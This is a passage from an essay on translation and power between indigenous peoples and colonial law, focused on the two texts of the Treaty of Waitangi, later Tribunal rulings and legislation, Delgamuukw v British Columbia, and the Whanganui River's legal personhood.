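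Suppose a woman takes her employer to court over unpaid overtime. The judge can count the hours and order him to pay. But if she also objects that nobody should have to sell their time in order to eat, the judge can't rule on that. Labour law begins with a contract in which she sold her time, so she has to describe her work as something for sale before she can claim anything. According to *Criticism of Capitalism and Wage-Capital Conflict*, Lyotard saw wage labour as "an intractable wrong" that workers cannot express in a language they share with capital.

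The judge may understand the woman's complaint perfectly and still have no rule under which it counts, so a differend does not require a misunderstanding. This makes Lyotard's idea easier to defend than the claim that whole value systems are untranslatable.

It also means that a differend can end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* distinguishes Lyotard's view from an "anything goes" relativism. He thought people should look for new ways of speaking in which the victim can state the wrong. In 1992, for example, the High Court of Australia held that native title had survived British settlement. That gave people like the Yolngu clans the rule Blackburn could not find, but the mine at Gove had by then been running for about twenty years.

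### Languages that have to give way

Lyotard had courts and contracts in mind, while Asad (2009), in *The concept of cultural translation in British social anthropology*, writes about scholars who describe other people's lives in English for readers at home. He first published the essay in 1986, largely as a reply to Gellner, who invented the word "boble". Asad objects to translators who claim to reveal meanings hidden from the speakers themselves. He thinks they act more like psychoanalysts than linguists, although the people they describe never see the analysis. The research centre BCMCR's *Cultural Translation and academic appropriation* gives the example of an anthropologist who detects a "hidden pattern" in a people's festivals and concludes that they believe in a god much like the one the anthropologist already knows.

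Asad also argues that languages are unequal, by which he means unequal in power rather than in vocabulary or expressiveness. A Sudanese herder who needs a permit or a court order may have to make his case in terms that came from English law, while an English official seldom has to learn the herder's terms. Over the years the herder's language changes to fit the English ones. Asad's own example is Arabic, which in his view has moved closer to English and French since the nineteenth century, largely through translation, while those languages have changed little in return.

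English has also borrowed from Māori. New Zealanders who speak only English now use Māori words such as *mana* (authority or standing), and such words appear in some of the country's statutes. Asad argues only that weaker languages are more likely to give way, so this borrowing is consistent with his view. In 1840, though, it wasn't obvious which language in New Zealand was weaker, since there were about 2,000 settlers and perhaps 80,000 Māori.

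### Two texts of one treaty

Captain William Hobson of the Royal Navy arrived in New Zealand in January 1840 with instructions to obtain sovereignty for Britain with the chiefs' consent. He and his helpers drafted a treaty in English. On the night of 4 February the missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated it into Māori, and the next day Williams read their version aloud to the chiefs, or *rangatira*, at Waitangi in the far north. Between 43 and 46 of them signed it on 6 February. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed the treaty, all but about 39 of them on a Māori text.

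The table compares the main promises, using Hugh Kawharu's English translation for the Māori text. Kawharu, a Māori scholar, tried to show how the signatories would have understood the Māori text. The Waitangi Tribunal's *English text* includes both originals and his translation and notes.

| | English text | Māori text, in Kawharu's translation |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs give | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" over their territories | "the complete government" (*kāwanatanga*) over their land |
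| What they keep | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other properties | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" (*tino rangatiratanga*) over lands, villages and all treasures (*taonga*) |
| Sale of land | The Queen has an exclusive right to buy land that its owners wish to sell | The chiefs will sell land to the Queen's agent at an agreed price |
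| What everyone gains | The rights and privileges of British subjects | The same rights and duties (*tikanga*) as the people of England |

To a British official in 1840, sovereignty meant the supreme power to make and enforce law for everyone in a territory. A chief who gave it up would become a subject, however much land he kept. According to NZHistory, the government's history site, Māori had no direct equivalent, because each chief had authority in his own area and nobody ruled the whole country.

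Williams chose *kāwanatanga*, formed from the English word "governor" and a Māori ending. His listeners knew the word *kāwana* from the Bible and from the governor of New South Wales. Kawharu thinks they could not possibly have understood *kāwanatanga* as sovereignty, since nothing in their experience corresponded to that. This may be slightly too strong. Pontius Pilate is a *kāwana* in the Māori New Testament, and anyone who had heard the Easter story knew that a governor could have a man put to death. But Pilate also governed a country that still had its own high priests and its own law, so the comparison could have suggested either a ruler over Māori or an authority alongside their own.

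*Tino rangatiratanga* was much more familiar. It comes from *rangatira*, and Kawharu says *tino* suggests the quintessence of a thing. A chief would have heard a promise of complete control according to his people's own customs. Kawharu reports that "trusteeship" is the accepted modern approximation for chieftainship. Rayner had used a similar word for the Lagos chief. The English text promises only "possession", which a person can have under somebody else's law.

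Where the English text has "other properties", the Māori text has *taonga*, which covers heirlooms, sacred places, genealogies and the Māori language. *Tikanga* usually means customs, so a listener could have taken the last promise to mean that the Queen would protect Māori customs.

Williams could have used better words for sovereignty. He had also translated the declaration of independence that northern chiefs signed in 1835, using *kīngitanga* (kingship) and *mana* for the sovereign power that the chiefs said belonged to them alone. Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki* mentions historians who think *mana* or *tino rangatiratanga* would have been closer to the English. In *Whakamāori E07*, Anaha Hiini translated the English text into Māori again and wrote that the chiefs were to give up their *rangatiratanga*. If Williams had done the same,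 the chiefs would have been asked to give up in the first article the *rangatiratanga* that the Queen guaranteed them in the second.

Nobody knows whether Williams avoided those words because he feared that no chief would sign or because he thought *kāwanatanga* described what Hobson was really offering, but the effect on the listeners was the same either way.

### What a fair translation would have taken

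An interpreter following Davidson would begin by assuming that the chiefs made sense. On 5 February several of them told Hobson to go home. The mission printer William Colenso recorded Te Kemara saying that he might agree if he and the Governor were to be equal, but not if the Governor were high up and he were "a worm, a crawler". Others asked for the same assurance before they signed. If *kāwanatanga* meant sovereignty to them, they signed away the equality they had insisted on the day before. They much more likely took it to mean something compatible with equality.

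The British officials also had a coherent view, in which Māori would keep the land and the Queen would make the law. But they wrote it in English, which was not the language of the Māori chiefs who signed.

Linguistic hospitality would have required taking the time to explain the foreign idea. Hobson could have kept the English word and told the chiefs what it would allow the Queen's judges to do, including hanging a chief for an act his own people considered right. Just before the signing, Colenso asked Hobson whether the chiefs understood the treaty, and Hobson answered that if they did not, it was no fault of his.

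The debate on 5 February was open and extensive by the standards of colonial treaties. But the chiefs were debating a Māori text and Hobson's spoken promises, while his government would rely on an English text that hardly any of them had signed. No disinterested foreigner was there to point this out, and the missionaries who explained the treaty had their own reasons to want it.

### From a nullity to the 2014 finding

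The British government acted on the English text. Settlers soon outnumbered Māori, and after the wars of the 1860s the government confiscated large areas of land. In 1877 the Chief Justice, James Prendergast, called the treaty "a simple nullity" as a cession of sovereignty, because he thought Māori had never had a government capable of ceding it. Māori who wanted to enforce the treaty now faced the problem Lyotard describes. People could understand their complaint, but a court that followed Prendergast could not treat a breach of the treaty as a legal wrong.

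In 1975 Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry, to hear Māori claims that the Crown (the government as a legal party) had broken the treaty's principles. The Tribunal must also decide issues that arise from differences between the texts, as its *Meaning of the treaty* explains. Since neither text could serve as a neutral check on the other, judges and Tribunal members developed "principles" such as partnership and the active protection of Māori interests. These are comparables in Ricoeur's sense, because no signatory in 1840 would have found them in either text.

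The Waitangi Tribunal issued its most important ruling on the Treaty's wording in November 2014. *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) sets out its reasoning. Britain intended to acquire sovereignty but did not clearly explain this. Hobson and his agents told the chiefs that the Governor would control British subjects and so protect Māori. The chiefs agreed to that and expected to be the Governor's equals, each side having its own sphere. They expected to negotiate the details later for places where the two populations mixed.

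The Tribunal concluded that the agreement was what the chiefs had assented to, not what Britain had wanted. It thought that Britain had to make its intentions absolutely clear because Britain had drafted and explained the treaty. English courts similarly often read an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, so the stronger party's own law gave both parties something close to a shared reason.

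According to the NZ Herald, the finding reversed the Tribunal's position in earlier reports. It covers only what the signatories in the north understood in February 1840, and does not address how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today or who should govern now. Te Kemara refused to be ruled and then signed after hearing assurances, so he did not agree to be ruled, even if his fear of becoming a worm shows that he foresaw a powerful Governor.

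Several hundred people gathered to hear the result. The Northland Age reported that they cheered when the Tribunal's manager, Julie Tangaere, told them that their ancestors "did not give away their mana". Claimants had now heard an official body use "mana", the word that Williams had left out in 1840. The government replied that the Crown was still sovereign.

### The Treaty Principles Bill and after

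In 2023 the centre-right National Party formed a coalition government with two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First. ACT rejects the 2014 finding and holds that the chiefs ceded sovereignty completely. Rātana (2026), in *Where political parties stand on Te Tiriti o Waitangi*, summarises the three principles in ACT's Treaty Principles Bill: Parliament is sovereign; the law protects the rights that tribes had when they signed, if treaty settlements recognise those rights; and everyone has equal legal rights.

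Many people who did not object to equal rights opposed the bill because it would have replaced principles judges had developed over decades with ones drafted by a single party. The bill's second principle would also have made the rights of 1840 depend on what later governments had agreed to recognise. In August 2024 the Tribunal recommended that the government abandon the policy (Te Ao Māori News, *Waitangi Tribunal urges coalition to kill Treaty Principles Bill*, 2024).

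The bill did produce an open debate. It set off the largest protest in the country's history, and Parliament received more than 300,000 written submissions, about nine in ten of them against. On 10 April 2025 Parliament voted it down 112 to 11, with only ACT in favour.

The majority voted against the bill for different reasons. Te Pāti Māori, the Māori Party, opposed it because it would have weakened the treaty. New Zealand First also voted against it, but wants general references to treaty principles replaced by specific duties or removed from the law. The two parties disagreed about the next case, as Ruth and Daniel did about the Harts.

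In February 2026 the Cabinet agreed to weaken or remove treaty clauses in 18 statutes, so that none of those clauses would require officials to do more than "take into account" the treaty or its principles (the Waitangi Tribunal's *Te Tinihanga o ngā Mātāpono* (2026)). Some of these statutes had told officials to "give effect to" them. The weaker wording can change the outcome of a decision. Suppose an official has to decide whether a company may take gravel from a river beside a burial ground. She may have to refuse if she must give effect to a duty to protect such places, but if she need only take that duty into account, she can consider the graves carefully and still approve the permit.

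Justice Minister Paul Goldsmith denied that this would weaken the Crown's obligations. He told reporters that Parliament had used several phrases over the years and that the law needed consistency, according to 1News' *'Prejudice': Tribunal finds reforms breach multiple Treaty principles* (2026). Both sides could accept consistency as a reason, but it doesn't support this change, since raising every clause to the standard of "give effect to" would be just as consistent. Goldsmith would need a further argument, perhaps that a strong duty to follow vague principles makes the law hard to predict. His own ministry's officials had warned him against the change, as The Spinoff's *Ten takeaways from the Waitangi Tribunal’s treaty clause review inquiry* notes.

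On 31 July the Tribunal found that the plan breached several treaty principles. It asked the government to stop until it had designed any reform with Māori. The government refused, according to *Government rejects tribunal call to halt treaty clause review* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026), which it could do because Tribunal recommendations of this kind are not binding. Three bills on treaty references followed in September, according to *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (Tukaki, 2026).

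The coalition won 65 of the 130 seats in the November election, one short of a majority, and needs the seven members of the centrist Opportunity Party to govern (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). ACT had campaigned to wind up the Tribunal, while Opportunity insists on leaving it alone, as Chapman (2026) reported on 1 December in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*. So the future of the Tribunal, which decides what the treaty's words meant, now depends partly on a bargain between parties whose voters are mostly not Māori.

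### Songs as evidence in British Columbia

Courts can change their own terms, as the Supreme Court of Canada did in *Delgamuukw v British Columbia* (1997). In 1984 hereditary chiefs of the Gitxsan and the Wet'suwet'en, neighbouring peoples in northern British Columbia, had sued for ownership of about 58,000 square kilometres of land and jurisdiction over it. They had few old documents, but they had the *adaawk*, histories that each Gitxsan house owns and recites, and the *kungax*, songs and dances that tie a Wet'suwet'en house to its territory.

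The trial judge, Allan McEachern, heard evidence for more than 300 days. When a Gitxsan elder, Mary Johnson, prepared to sing a song from her *adaawk*, McEachern objected that he had "a tin ear", but she sang it anyway. In his 1991 judgment he gave the oral histories no independent weight, partly because they mixed fact with belief and he could not treat them as literally true. Quoting Thomas Hobbes, he described the lives of the claimants' ancestors as "nasty, brutish and short".

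McEachern had good reason to worry about histories that the claimants themselves had handed down and that favoured their claim. But charity would have required him to ask how the Gitxsan guard against mistakes and invention. They recite these histories, the *adaawk*, at feasts, in front of guests from other houses who know the boundaries and have reasons to object to a false claim. This is a form of public scrutiny that Sen should recognise. McEachern instead measured the *adaawk* against written records, but oral history can never prove anything by itself if it counts only where a document confirms it.

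The Supreme Court saw this problem, and Chief Justice Antonio Lamer wrote that courts must adapt the law of evidence and place oral histories "on an equal footing" with the documents they were used to. A judge now has to listen to the song and decide what it shows. His ruling did not require judges to believe every history, and in 2001 the same court warned them not to stretch such evidence beyond what it can support.

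Lamer also adapted the word "title" to fit Aboriginal ties to land, as Blackburn would not do with "property". He described Aboriginal title as a community's shared right to the exclusive use of land, which it can give up only to the Crown. He added that the holders may not use the land in ways that destroy their tie to it. For example, a people who claim a place because of its ceremonies could not turn it into a car park. That restriction would seem strange to an English landowner but not to Ruth.

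Having to use the court's language still put the claimants at a disadvantage. They first claimed ownership and jurisdiction for each house separately. On appeal they instead claimed Aboriginal title and self-government for each of the two peoples as a whole, which fitted Canadian law better. The Supreme Court then gave this change as one reason it could not decide who held the land, and ordered a new trial, which never took place. It also took the Crown's sovereignty for granted, so the Gitxsan had to prove their title to the Crown without the Crown having to prove its own.

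### The Whanganui River as a legal person

The Māori tribes of the Whanganui River, in New Zealand's North Island, have a saying, "I am the River and the River is me." They regard the river as an ancestor and a single living whole. English law divides a river into its bed, its banks and its water. Under one old rule, whoever owns the bank is presumed to own the bed as far as the middle of the stream. The tribes began a court case over the riverbed in 1938, and in 1962 the Court of Appeal applied that rule against them. Under this ruling, their ancestors had sold the bed when they sold land beside the river, even though nobody had mentioned the bed.

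Both sides could have kept arguing about who owned the riverbed. A charitable judge might have worked out that the tribes had never thought of it as a separate thing to sell. But a ruling in their favour would still have treated the river, which they regard as an ancestor, as property.

In 2017 Parliament passed the Te Awa Tupua Act, which recognises the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole" that includes its physical and metaphysical elements. The Act makes the river a legal person, which can own property and go to court, and gives it the parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned. Two people speak for the river, one chosen by the tribes and one by the Crown. The settlement also included an apology and 80 million New Zealand dollars.

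"Legal person" is one of Ricoeur's comparables for "ancestor" rather than a translation of it. The English term also covers companies, which nobody regards as ancestors, but it serves part of the same purpose because it lets people sue on the river's behalf without first saying who owns it. The rest of the Act shows more hospitality. It states the tribes' saying in Māori as well as in English and requires officials to take account of the values behind it when they make decisions about the river, so the stronger language, unusually, has to accommodate the weaker one.

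The Act was negotiated out of court and followed a long public process, including a Tribunal report in 1999. The tribes and the Crown could sign it for different reasons. For the tribes, it recognised an ancestor, while a minister who did not care about ancestors could still welcome the end of a very old lawsuit. The Act left some disputes unresolved. It preserves existing private property rights and does not decide who has rights in the water, and a power company kept its permission to divert some of the headwaters. A future claim by the tribes for the return of all the river's water would test how much the two sides agree on.

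### Why claimants still want a forum

Most claimants use the stronger party's institutions, though a reader of Lyotard might conclude that they should avoid them. Māori brought 415 claims to the northern inquiry alone, and the Tribunal held 26 hearings on them between 2013 and 2017 (Waitangi Tribunal, 2024). The Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en chiefs chose to sue, as Amodu Tijani had. Without a common forum, they would have had no judgment to appeal against, and the other side would have kept the land.

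These claimants objected to having an opponent as judge, or a judge who knew only the opponent's words, but they could hardly have thought that courts were useless. Some British politicians saw the first problem before the treaty. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014) quotes an 1837 parliamentary committee that advised against letting settlers' assemblies govern indigenous peoples. Because settlers everywhere had disputes with indigenous peoples, the committee considered an assembly "virtually a party" that "ought not to be the judge". Britain nevertheless gave New Zealand's settlers a parliament in 1852.

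Indigenous peoples are still asking for forums with more power over governments. Te Pāti Māori wants to make the treaty binding on the Crown, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *Te Pāti Māori unveils policy to make Te Tiriti binding for Crown*. In Canada, peoples with modern treaties want an independent federal watchdog because holding the government to its promises takes money they could otherwise spend on services for their citizens. A bill to create one passed the House of Commons in September 2026 and went to the Senate (Windspeaker's *Treaty Nations seek relief from costly disputes* (2026)).

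A better forum would not remove the inequality that worried Asad. Even the Waitangi Tribunal, which has Māori members and often sits on *marae* (Māori meeting grounds), exists under an Act that Parliament could repeal. But people who have a forum can use it to demand changes in how it works. Mary Johnson had to sing to a judge who did not want to listen, but her song was part of the record when the Supreme Court told judges that they must listen.
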